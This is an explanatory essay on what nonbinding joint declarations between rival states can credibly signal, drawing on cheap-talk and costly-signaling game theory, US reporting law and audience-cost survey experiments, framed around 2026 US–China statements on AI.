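# What Joint Declarations Between Rivals Can Credibly Signal: Cheap Talk, Audience Costs and US–China Statements on AI

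## What a nonbinding joint declaration is and what rivals need to learn from it

A joint declaration is a political statement that two or more leaders issue together without creating a legal obligation. Rival states have long used such statements to record what they agree on and to promise restraint. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China pledged to base their relations on respect for sovereignty, nonaggression and the peaceful settlement of disputes. They established full diplomatic relations in 1979. The two governments have since issued joint or parallel texts on arms sales to Taiwan, climate change, commercial hacking and, in 2026, artificial intelligence.

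Officials take care over single verbs in nonbinding statements, even though a government that ignores such a statement breaks no law and its partner has no court to turn to. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) cites a Federal Trade Commission official who said that the State Department, when it reviews a nonbinding text, may ask for "shall" to be changed to "intend to".

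Loose wording can also do harm. In 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a Basic Principles Agreement to set out how the superpowers would deal with each other. Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, describes it as vague and, worse, misleading, because it wrongly suggested that Washington accepted the Soviet position on peaceful coexistence and on competition in other regions. The wording of a declaration matters at least because it settles what each side may later complain about. Whether it also gives either side a reason to believe the other depends on the consequences for a side that breaks it.

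### Four kinds of text

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever a country's domestic law calls it. The parties must observe its terms, and a state that violates them is liable for reparations and open to countermeasures. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may withdraw on the treaty's own terms or with the other parties' consent. The convention limits withdrawal from treaties that have no exit clause, and it lets parties suspend or end a treaty over another party's breach. As Lipson notes, any state can leave in practice, but the rules make clear when a state has done so unlawfully.

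A joint statement is a single text that both governments issue, usually after a meeting. Signing it does not make it a treaty. Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which the State Department still cites as a document with only political or moral weight. In the American view, whether a text is binding depends on whether the parties intend to bind themselves in law. Firm language does not reliably show that intention. Bradley and colleagues collected more than 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department and found "will" in 84% of them, "agreement" in 46% and "shall" in 12%, although the State Department advises negotiators to keep such words out of nonbinding texts. Governments sometimes disagree about whether a text is binding, as when Tehran insisted that the 2015 nuclear deal was and Washington held that it was not. Neither side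 can rewrite a joint statement alone, but either can end it without notice or legal penalty, by announcing that it no longer holds or by ceasing to act on it.

Matched statements are separate texts that each government issues in near-identical words, in place of one signed document. The Trump–Xi statements on AI in 2026 are an example. Each government can amend, reinterpret or withdraw its own text without asking the other. The matching wording is the only public evidence of a bargain, so a later change to one text gives the other side new information. American officials may not treat such a text as purely unilateral just because it stands alone, since State Department regulations require them to check whether an apparently one-sided undertaking is part of a larger bilateral set.

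A readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting between leaders, is weaker still because the other government has not agreed to any of it. The public learned of Barack Obama and Xi Jinping's 2015 understanding on cybersecurity through a White House fact sheet and a Chinese readout that were worded differently. Eight years later, Bradley and colleagues noted that the underlying agreement was still undisclosed. Either government can revise its account at will, and if the accounts differ, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government broke a promise or never made it.

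### Why governments choose informal texts

States often make their own commitments less credible by choosing a nonbinding form or leaving out monitoring and dispute settlement. Guzman, a legal scholar, finds this puzzling, since international law offers few means of enforcement and one might expect states to make their promises as firm as they can.

Lipson explains that a treaty makes a promise more credible by staking the nation's reputation on it. An informal agreement lets a government avoid such a visible pledge, bypass the politics of ratification, move quickly and quietly, and stay free to change or renounce the terms. Informal agreements can also cover major issues, such as the one the United States and the Soviet Union used to settle the Cuban missile crisis.

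Ratification is a major consideration for the United States because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. When a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he said getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible". Leaders issue joint statements during or at the end of a meeting, which leaves no time for ratification, and the contents are usually too general to raise questions of compliance. Bradley and colleagues name two exceptions to this generality: the communiqués with China that began in Shanghai and the Obama–Xi understanding of 2015. Both contain promises between rivals that are specific enough to break.

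Secrecy is less of a motive for a declaration because leaders publish it for people to read. The public text can still rest on a private understanding.

The flexibility that makes a nonbinding text easy to leave also makes it harder to believe. In the talks that produced a weapons reduction agreement in 2003, George W. Bush proposed a nonbinding text, but Vladimir Putin held out for a binding one, partly to be sure that the United States was firmly committed. *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a set of slides by Hathaway for the Council of Europe, lists signaling among the reasons for preferring binding form. An antitrust official at the Justice Department was more hopeful about nonbinding agreements, describing them as "trust-building exercises" that the department tends to use with China, India and Russia until a relationship can support something firmer. That is plausible for antitrust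 regulators, who want much the same thing, but less obviously true of two governments that each fear the other's military use of AI.

### What Congress gets to see

Since September 2023 the executive branch has had to report some nonbinding texts to Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 covered only binding agreements until December 2022, when Congress extended it to "qualifying non-binding instruments". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called this step the first of its kind (Congressional Record, 2022). A text qualifies if one could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. The State Department must send Congress these texts every month, with the legal authority for each, and publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect.

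A presidential declaration with China on AI looks like an obvious candidate for significance under the State Department's implementing rule. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2023), lists factors including importance to relations with another country, a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and public interest. The department's December correction, in the Federal Register's *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2023), removed a phrase that might have implied no single factor was enough. The rule also covers sets of documents, whatever their form, so splitting a declaration into two matched texts would not by itself exempt it.

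But the same rule contains an exception that fits summits. If a text records the general outcomes of a meeting between senior American officials and foreign counterparts, and the government publishes it within 30 days, then "in most instances" the State Department will not submit it to Congress as a significant instrument. A leaders' declaration released on the day of the meeting may therefore never appear in a monthly report unless a committee asks for it. Committees sometimes do ask, as in April 2025, when the senior Democrat on the Senate committee demanded the text of the administration's detention arrangements with El Salvador. The department included the diplomatic notes in its report for May.

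Other gaps in the law matter more for anything secret. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) points out that the law excludes instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. That exclusion could cover many instruments on military AI, although the State Department has reported one multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. The law also requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but not nonbinding oral promises.

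Compliance is patchy even where the duty is clear. *International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, examined 311 agreements and instruments that the State Department had reported between October 2023 and March 2025. A quarter of the nonbinding ones had arrived late. The department does not ask agencies to confirm that they have nothing more to send, so it cannot be sure its lists are complete. The publisher of the website Lawfare has sued over late and missing publications, and in August 2026 a federal court let most of the case go ahead.

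Congress receives a copy of a nonbinding instrument but does not vote on it. An agency can conclude one without prior authorization from the State Department, and failing to report it does not affect its status. The duty to report can make it easier for legislators to notice a breach of the instrument, but it imposes no penalty for the breach.

### What a rival cannot see, and what a broken word costs

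Each government knows its own plans but has to guess at the other's. Political scientists call what only one side knows private information, and they call a government's hidden intention its type. A government that means to exploit its partner's restraint will sound as sincere when it signs a pledge as one that means to keep it, because the exploiter gains most when the partner believes the promise.

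**Cheap talk** is a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender, can't be checked when it is sent, and binds nobody. It can still be useful when interests coincide. For example, two ships' captains who want to avoid a collision have no reason to lie about which way they will turn. Cheap talk fails when one side would benefit from misleading the other.

A **costly signal** is a statement or act that a sender with other intentions would lose too much by copying. The loss can be small, as long as it is greater than what a government planning to cheat would gain from cheating.

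In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) uses the political scientist James Fearon's distinction between two ways of attaching a cost to a signal. **Sinking costs** means bearing a cost up front that the sender can't recover whatever it does later, as when allies spend money in peacetime to coordinate their armies. **Tying hands** means creating a cost that the sender bears only if it breaks its word. A country that joins the World Trade Organization ties its hands to some degree, because violating the rules exposes it to penalties.

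A joint declaration involves few sunk costs. Summits take up officials' time, and a leader may face some criticism for standing beside a rival, but a government that plans to cheat can bear both. Any reason for the rival to believe the declaration must therefore come mostly from tied hands. With no court to impose a penalty, that leaves **audience costs**, the penalties that citizens, elites or other states impose on a leader for going back on a public commitment. These arise only if the audience notices the breach and objects to it. Even tied hands do not guarantee compliance. Military alliances usually rest on treaties, yet by a count that Martin cites, their members break their commitments about 25% of the time when war comes.

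Scholars developed the idea of audience costs mostly for threats. If a leader warns a rival that an invasion will mean war, then does nothing when the rival invades, the failure is public and the leader looks weak at home and abroad. A declaration of restraint on AI is an **assurance**, a promise not to do something harmful, and breaking one can help a leader at home. If a government promises to keep AI out of some class of weapons and then puts it in, the harm falls on the rival. The leader can present the breach at home as strength, or as a sensible answer to the rival's own cheating, and may well be applauded for it. The leader may also be able to break the promise in secret, which is hardly possible for someone who has backed down from a public threat.

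The SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons shows how this can look from inside a government. The United States signed it in 1979 but never ratified it. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Lipson recounts that the administration argued for another year about whether it meant this. In May 1982 Ronald Reagan told reporters that the agreement "simply legitimizes an arms race", but later that month he publicly gave the same assurance. By 1985 he was accusing Moscow of irreversible violations and reserving the right to respond. Reagan's own supporters probably wouldn't have punished him for abandoning a treaty he had disparaged, so the risk that Moscow would abandon it too was more likely what restrained him.

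It therefore matters who is watching. Most accounts of audience costs start with voters, but it takes survey evidence to show whether voters punish a broken assurance, and in China they cannot remove the national leader at an election. Legislatures have more precise tools, since they can hold hearings, refuse funding or write a pledge into law. Congress did the last of these when it passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act to carry out a nonbinding scheme against conflict diamonds. After that, the United States could not have retreated from the scheme without changing or breaking the statute.

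Party elites (the ministers, generals and senior politicians a leader depends on) see more than the public does and may learn of a secret breach. But they do not always favor restraint, and some may have urged the breach.

Of a declaration's audiences, the rival has the clearest motive to punish a breach. It can resume whatever it had agreed to stop, without persuading anyone else that the other side acted in bad faith. But it has to detect the breach first, and retaliating may end the restraint it wanted to preserve.

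Third states have less at stake in any one promise, but they can still trust a state that breaks one less in their own dealings with it. Negotiators often expect the loss of reputation to be smaller when the broken text was nonbinding. Lipson adds that a state with a poor record of keeping its promises has little reputation to lose by making another. Third states can therefore put much more pressure on a government with a good reputation than on one that has already lost it.

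## What game theory says that free and costly statements can reveal

### Messages that cost nothing

Free messages can inform a listener only to the extent that the speaker and the listener want the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave this idea its standard form. In the model, a sender who knows a number sends a message about it to a receiver who doesn't, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the sender in effect divides the possible values into ranges and reveals only which range contains the true one. Crawford and Sobel also showed that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences grow more alike, provided that they settle on the equilibrium with the most ranges.

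Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government has privately chosen a level of restraint in a weapons program, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its rival considers every level equally likely and will match whatever level it expects. The government would like the rival to show 0.1 more restraint than it plans to show itself. The rival can't trust an exact figure, because the government would exaggerate, the rival would adjust for that, and the government would exaggerate further. But two vague statements can be credible if "modest restraint" means anything below 0.3 and "serious restraint" means anything above. The rival responds with the average of the range it hears, 0.15 or 0.65. A government planning exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is midway between the two, so it has no preference. Governments planning less do better with "modest" and those planning more do better with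 "serious", so both have reason to tell the truth. If the government wanted its rival to show at least 0.25 more restraint than it did, no dividing line would work and the rival would learn nothing. Vague wording in a communiqué therefore doesn't prove that the text is empty, and when the parties' interests partly conflict, precise free statements deserve more distrust than vague ones.

There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker may as well say anything. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, consider it absurd when the two sides share a language and would both gain from honest talk, since people start from a statement's ordinary meaning and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. For statements about the speaker's plans, Farrell and Rabin turn that question into two tests. A message is self-committing if the speaker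 has a reason to carry it out once they think the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners each choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both choose high effort and 6 if both choose low. If they choose differently, the one who chose low effort gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each partner does better with low effort whatever the other does, so a speaker who promises high effort has no reason to keep the promise, and the listener has no reason to respond in kind even if the promise is true.

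In the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together and 7 each if they both hunt rabbits. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects her partner to hunt the stag does best by hunting it too. But a hunter who has already decided on rabbits also wants her partner to believe the promise, since she gets 8 if her partner goes for the stag and only 7 otherwise. Aumann (1990) therefore argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* that an agreement to hunt the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

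Aumann's objection applies directly to declarations of restraint, since a government that plans to build a weapon still wants its rival to abstain. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. They also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Experiments give their view only limited support. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self Enforcing*, found that even informative communication did not necessarily lead players to the outcome that was best for both. A defense ministry that has to plan for a dishonest rival can also place little weight on the average honesty of experimental subjects.

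### How talk could prevent an arms race

In Aumann's example, each hunter knows the other's payoffs, but rival governments usually don't know each other's. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that free messages can achieve much more under this uncertainty than Aumann's objection suggests.

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Almost every government's first choice is for neither side to build, but it would rather build than face an armed rival without the weapon. Each has its own cost of building, political as well as financial, which the other cannot see. For a few governments, this cost is so low that they build no matter what the other does.

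These few can start a race that hardly anyone wants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the private cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, that facing an armed rival without the weapon means a loss of 12, and that having the weapon alone is worth 0.5. Only the 5% of governments with a cost below 0.5 always build. But adding a 5% chance of losing 12 is enough to make a government with a cost of 1 build too, and the share of builders rises to about 11%. The greater danger then leads governments with costs of up to about 1.7 to build, which raises the share to 17%, and the process continues until every government builds. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is certain if the distribution of costs meets what they call the multiplier condition. The condition holds if, for every possible cost, the share of governments with that cost or a lower one, multiplied by the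 loss from facing an armed rival without the weapon, is at least as large as the cost itself.

Baliga and Sjöström then let each government call itself a dove or a hawk before it decides whether to build. These messages can be informative even though every government wants the other side to stay unarmed and so has a reason to say "dove". In one equilibrium, governments of middling toughness say "hawk". They care most about making the same choice as their rival, and saying "hawk" lets them predict that choice, because both governments refrain if both say "hawk" and both build if only one does. Normal governments, which have high costs of building, say "dove" and mean it. The toughest governments also say "dove", because they want to arm against an unprepared rival. If both governments say "dove", normal ones refrain and the toughest build.

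Talk works because the middling governments do not say "dove". A normal government that hears "dove" therefore knows that the other government is either normal too or one of the rare tough ones, and fear cannot spread through governments in between. If governments that always build are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero.

The result holds only if governments that would build regardless are very rare and the advantage of having the weapon alone is small, so that the situation is nearly always a stag hunt. If both governments want the weapon even if the other does not build it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and talk is useless. The race must also come from doubt about the other side's motives. Talk cannot stop a race caused by an unreliable warning system, for example. It is uncertain whether military AI meets these conditions. Many of its advocates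 in both countries value it because they hope to have more of it than the other side.

Even where the conditions hold, a friendly message does not show that a particular rival is sincere, because the most dangerous governments send it too. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British. British leaders knew that Germany's strength was hard to assess, but thought that trusting Hitler was a chance worth taking. Hitler had no intention of respecting the treaty. By contrast, Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both sides may have been sincere in the 1963 test ban treaty. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

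### Threats that cost something

A promise can pass the test that Aumann's hunters fail if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Farrell and Rabin discuss two firms that agree to cut output to raise prices. A firm that plans to cheat still wants its competitor to cut output, so proposing the agreement doesn't reveal whether a firm is sincere. But if the price war after a breach would leave the cheater worse off than if the firms had never cooperated, only a sincere firm has a reason to make the proposal.

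*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) presents the best-known model of such costs in international politics. In the model, which is about crises, a leader wants to convince a challenger that the country will fight over a disputed interest. The leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, or tie hands with a public commitment that would be costly to break. In equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that no leader sends one and then fails to respond to a challenge. Leaders do better on average by tying hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

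In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff. A resolved leader chooses a signal that is too costly for an unresolved one to copy. The challenger then treats any smaller signal as evidence of weakness, so an unresolved leader gains nothing by sending one. Fearon found it puzzling that this reasoning does not seem to operate in every real crisis.

Tying hands does better on average than mobilizing, because a government that has staked its reputation is penalized only if it backs down after a challenge, while one that mobilizes has spent the money even if the challenger goes away. But some challengers cannot be deterred, and a leader who would otherwise have given way to them may now fight to avoid the penalty for backing down. A government that has promised restraint may instead keep its promise for too long while its rival cheats, for fear of looking like the side that broke its word.

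Tying hands loses both its advantages, smaller losses for the defender and the absence of bluffing, if audiences impose only small penalties. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case. In one of its numerical examples, a weak defender values the disputed prize at 0.8, and a convincing show of resolve would deter two-thirds of challengers. A penalty of 1.02 would make the weak defender fight, but its audiences can impose at most 0.6, so it bluffs at least some of the time. Challengers respond by testing defenders more often and sometimes meet one that fights, which makes war more likely than it would be with sunk costs. A slightly larger penalty can even hurt the defender on average. If weak and strong defenders both keep making the threat, the larger penalty deters nobody, and weak defenders lose more when they back down.

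Types separate when they send different messages, which reveals them, and pool when they all send the same message, which reveals nothing. Sunk costs could still separate the two types in this example, but the strong defender would have to spend a lot. It would need to spend about 0.53 (two-thirds of 0.8), which is what a successful bluff would be worth to the weak defender.

Sawada and colleagues propose a less costly method, in which a government commits to a signaling rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule specifies which costly act the government will perform if it turns out to be resolved and which if it does not, but leaves it free to fight or concede when the time comes. Because the rule prevents a weak government from imitating a resolved one, the acts only have to be distinguishable, and the least costly one is enough. In the example, the cost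 falls from 0.53 to 0.1. The usual meaning of a costly act can even be reversed. If the government is more likely than not to be resolved, it lowers its expected cost by doing nothing when it is resolved and performing the least costly act when it is weak, and an adversary who knows the rule would then read inaction as a sign of resolve.

Such a rule leaves the defender better off than tying hands does, and makes war less likely, when audiences can impose only small penalties. Tying hands is still better for the defender when they can impose large ones. Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could hold a government to its rule, and they say the American system of graded military alerts comes close to this. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would notice immediately if the United States lowered its alert, and said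 the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts.

The model concerns threats, but a similar rule could in principle support a promise. A law might require a government to announce publicly if it no longer considered a given restraint to be in its interest. This would help against a later change of mind, provided the government could not quietly drop the rule. It would do much less against a government that already intends to cheat when it signs, because the method depends on the government choosing the rule before it knows its own intentions.

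### Acts that combine several costs

Military signals rarely fit neatly into one of Fearon's categories. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, points out that mobilizing an army both sinks costs, because the state pays for it whatever happens, and ties hands, because it improves the chances of victory and so makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down. Since this doesn't depend on voters, an autocrat can tie hands by military means as well as an elected leader can, which undermines the view that democracies are especially able to make credible threats. Mobilization also creates another path to war, because two states may each mobilize enough to be willing to fight but too little to make the other back down. They then fight even though neither doubts the other's resolve. Slantchev illustrates the argument with China's entry into the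 Korean War.

Acts of restraint can combine costs in the same way. A government that scraps a weapons plant loses what it spent on the plant, and it would have to rebuild before it could break its promise. Scrapping the plant reveals more than a signature does because a government planning to cheat would lose a plant it intended to use.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's two categories, sinking costs and tying hands, cover only half of the possibilities. Quek classifies costs by when the sender incurs them, at the time of the signal or later, and by whether keeping its word changes the amount. This adds two categories. **Installment costs** come later, like tied-hands costs, but the sender bears them whether or not it keeps its word. The sender incurs **reducible costs** at the time of the signal and can recover some or all of them by keeping its word.

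An American nuclear base abroad combines two kinds of costly signal. The money spent on building it is a sunk cost, and the money for running it is paid in installments. But a government can stop paying installments, so it may also need to tie its hands, by making a commitment that would be damaging to break, for the later payments to be believable.

Reducible costs are common in crises. During the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantánamo. This made the threat to fight more credible because it reduced the losses the United States would suffer in a battle, though it did nothing to help win one. Nikita Khrushchev also received a Soviet military intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, shortly before he decided to write the letter of October 26 proposing a settlement. Quek compares this kind of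 signal to packing one's bags before threatening to move out.

In December 2017 Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. Each participant then learned about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and judged how likely X was to carry out its threat. The averages below are on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

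| Kind of cost in Quek's experiments | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Compared with a costless threat, a high reducible cost raised credibility by 1.84 points, a high sunk cost by 0.85 and a high tied-hands cost by 0.46. Installment costs raised it by 0.35, which could be due to chance. Low costs made no significant difference unless the sender could recover them. Quek suggests that people find it reasonable to believe a sender who has money to get back. If the pattern carries over to promises, the small costs of a summit would not make the words more credible.

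All four threats in the first column were free, yet their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of each scenario evidently affected the answers. The change along each row is therefore a better guide than the differences between rows, which compare kinds of cost. Participants also knew the exact size of the cost, whereas a real government has to guess what a signal costs its rival. Country X could also recover a reducible cost in full. Most importantly, participants judged a threat rather than a promise of restraint.

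### Why a promise is harder to prove than a threat

A state wants to seem more opposed to its rival than it is when it makes a threat, and less opposed than it is when it offers an assurance. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) builds on a distinction drawn by the political scientist Andrew Kydd between bargaining, in which states settle conflicts of interest they know they have, and reassurance, in which they reveal their motives and so avoid such conflicts. Two states can do both at once. Yoder notes that the United States bargains with China over Taiwan while being unsure whether China will use its growing power to uphold or challenge the rules of the world economy.

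Reassurance makes sense only if the receiver is uncertain about the sender's goals and those goals are not so hostile that the sender would rather pursue them at once than wait. The receiver must also be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the sender, or the sender would have no reason to calm its fears. Washington and Beijing plausibly meet all these conditions on AI. Neither knows how the other will use its most capable systems, and each can respond to distrust by speeding up its own military programs.

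Yoder finds that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve. One reason is that power shifts over time. A rising state has cause to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so its good behavior today is weak evidence of how it will behave once others can no longer restrain it. Growing power makes its threats more credible, however, because a state that is becoming stronger will be more willing to fight. Reassurance is a particular problem for AI, where a government may expect a future system to free it from constraints it now accepts.

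Honest signaling is also riskier for some senders than for others. A leader who truly intends to fight can create audience costs without expecting to incur them, whereas a state with good intentions often has to make itself more vulnerable to prove them. Many such states hesitate, which makes them easier for a hostile state to imitate because it has less cooperative behavior to copy.

It can also be hard to tell which issues an act of cooperation is about. A state may give way on an issue because it cares little about it, and the receiver may wrongly conclude that the two agree on more important things. States with hostile goals encourage this mistake, and they blame their uncooperative acts on issues that matter little to the receiver. In a bargaining dispute, by contrast, a state gains by showing which issues it cares about most, because it wants concessions on those. A pledge about one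 narrow military use of AI may be sincere and still reveal little about what the state intends for other uses.

Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance. But an assurance needs a penalty that falls on dishonest governments and largely spares honest ones, and the penalties that support a threat do not necessarily do this.

### A worked example

In Martin's simple model of a promise, Country A decides whether to join an institution, Country B decides whether to cooperate with A, and A then keeps or breaks its word. A reliable A gains more from continued cooperation than an unreliable one does, but without a penalty even a reliable A would be tempted to cheat. If the penalty is strong enough to restrain only the reliable type, and joining is free, both types join, so B learns nothing from A's decision and has to rely on what it already believed about A's reliability.

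B should still cooperate if A is likely enough to be reliable. The threshold is B's loss from betrayal divided by the sum of that loss and B's gain from successful cooperation. B needs to be more than 50% confident if the loss equals the gain, and more than 67% confident if the loss is twice the gain.

A numerical version of this model shows what a pledge of restraint can add. Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.4 probability that its rival is honest, meaning it will keep its pledge. Otherwise the rival is an exploiter, which gains 6 if it wins trust and then cheats. Other governments or the exploiter's own citizens detect the breach with probability *d*, and if they do, they impose a penalty *c* of 20, so the expected penalty is *d* × *c*.

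If *d* is 0.2, the expected penalty is 4. The exploiter still has a net gain of 2, so it makes the pledge, as an honest rival does. Because the types pool, the government's belief stays at 0.4, however formal the signing.

If *d* is 0.5, the expected penalty rises to 10 and cheating brings an average loss of 4. Exploiters therefore stop pledging, and a government that sees a pledge can be sure it comes from an honest rival. The threshold is a detection probability of 0.3, at which the expected penalty equals the gain.

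Real exploiters would not all respond alike. Some hide a breach better than others, and some have supporters who would approve of it. Suppose that at *d* = 0.5 only half of them are deterred. Out of 100 possible rivals, 40 are honest and pledge, 30 are exploiters and pledge anyway, and 30 are exploiters and stay silent. The government's belief on seeing a pledge is then

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57.

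Under Martin's rule, a government that would lose as much from betrayal as it would gain from cooperation would now cooperate, because its belief has risen from below 0.5 to above it. A government that would lose twice as much as it would gain would still refuse, because it needs a probability above 0.67. Two governments can therefore read the same text, agree on how sincere its author probably is, and reach opposite decisions.

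The example also shows how much the penalties needed for threats and promises differ. Almost everybody notices when a leader backs down from a public threat, so a penalty only slightly above 6 would deter a bluff. If the chance of detecting a secret breach of a promise is only 0.05, the penalty has to exceed 120 to deter it. Whether real audiences impose any penalty at all for a broken promise of restraint has to be tested by experiment.

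An upfront cost might avoid the problem of detection, since countries bear it before they can cheat. In Martin's model, a moderate cost separates reliable countries from unreliable ones because reliable countries stand to gain more from joining. A very high cost keeps both types out, and a very low one lets both in.

Now suppose that the honest rival gains only 4 from trust while the exploiter still gains 6, and that an upfront cost replaces the penalty. This is plausible for an arms pledge, because the honest side gains only its rival's restraint, while the exploiter also gains a military lead. Both types will accept a cost below 4, only the exploiter will accept one between 4 and 6, and neither will accept one above 6. An upfront cost that is the same for both types therefore cannot single out the honest rival.

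A reducible cost could do better. Suppose each rival hands over a deposit of 20 and gets it back unless others detect a breach. With *d* at 0.5, an honest rival recovers its deposit and keeps its gain of 4, while an exploiter expects to lose 10 to gain 6. The deposit has the same effect as an audience cost of 20, without depending on anyone's anger after the breach. But it still depends on detection, and whoever holds the money must judge fairly. If an honest government had a one-in-five chance of losing its deposit to a false accusation, it would expect to lose 4, its entire gain from trust.

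## Do citizens punish leaders who break their word? Experiments in the United States and China

Theorists can assume an audience cost of any size, but whether citizens actually turn against a leader who goes back on a public commitment has to be tested. Since 2007, political scientists have done this mainly with survey experiments. They describe an imaginary crisis to many people, vary what the leader says and does, and compare how many people approve of each version. Most of these experiments concern threats, and the few that concern promises of restraint give less reason to expect a penalty.

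### Voters, politburos and the press

The modern idea of audience costs comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). It models a crisis as a war of attrition in which two leaders continually choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. The penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. Leaders who care little about the dispute back down early to avoid a larger penalty, so each side learns about the other's resolve from how long it holds out. Fearon expected the penalty to be larger in democracies, where voters can remove a leader, and concluded that democracies could signal their intentions more clearly than other states.

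Fearon's audiences included kings, rival ministers and politburos as well as voters. In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks (2008) argues that the leader of any kind of state faces audience costs if domestic groups can and will work together to punish the leader, if they disapprove of backing down, and if foreigners can see all this. Senior officials in a one-party state may be able to remove a leader even though ordinary citizens cannot. Weeks also found, in records of military disputes, that countries threatened by a one-party state responded with military action about as often as countries threatened by a democracy. If the threatened countries had thought one-party leaders could bluff without being punished at home, they should have resisted those leaders more often.

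The fact that China is a one-party state does not establish whether its leaders would face punishment for breaking a promise. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Xi Jinping's colleagues can discipline him, and Weeks's evidence concerns threats rather than promises.

Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs depend on a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded or failed. This again gives democracies an advantage, though a smaller one when a government can break its pledge in secret.

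### The price of an empty threat

Most later experiments follow the design of Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). American adults read that one country had invaded another. In one version the president stayed out, and in others the president threatened to intervene and then did not. The United States does not fight in any version, so a difference in approval of the president must come from the empty threat. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, its motive, its military strength and the American interests at stake, so that no single detail could explain the result.

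The mildest empty threat, a purely verbal one, lowered public support for the president by 16 percentage points. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) report in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that 72% of Tomz's respondents attributed their disapproval to the president's saying one thing and doing another. Most of them worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority objected to dishonesty in itself. This makes it harder to extend the finding on empty threats to promises of restraint, because a government that breaks such a promise may look dishonest but does not look irresolute.

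Some of the 16 points may have nothing to do with inconsistency. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) point out that people might dislike two things about a president's empty threat: the threat to use force and the failure to carry it out. They call disapproval of the threat itself a belligerence cost. Tomz's comparison adds it to disapproval of the retreat, because the other president in the comparison never made a threat. When Kertzer and Brutger separated the two, they concluded that earlier experiments may have exaggerated how much people care about consistency. Hawks mostly mind the retreat, while doves mind the threat as much as the retreat.

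People may also see an empty threat as a sign that the president is incompetent. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes an experiment, run with political scientist Nicholas Sambanis, in which a leader's perceived competence mattered more to people than the leader's care for the nation's reputation. The post concludes that existing research overestimates audience costs.

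If people judge leaders on competence, a leader with a good excuse for backing down should escape punishment. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this in 2012 by telling some respondents that the president had backed down after receiving new information. This excuse removed the penalty entirely. Approval was 39%, compared with 33% for a president who had stayed out from the start, and the difference could be due to chance.

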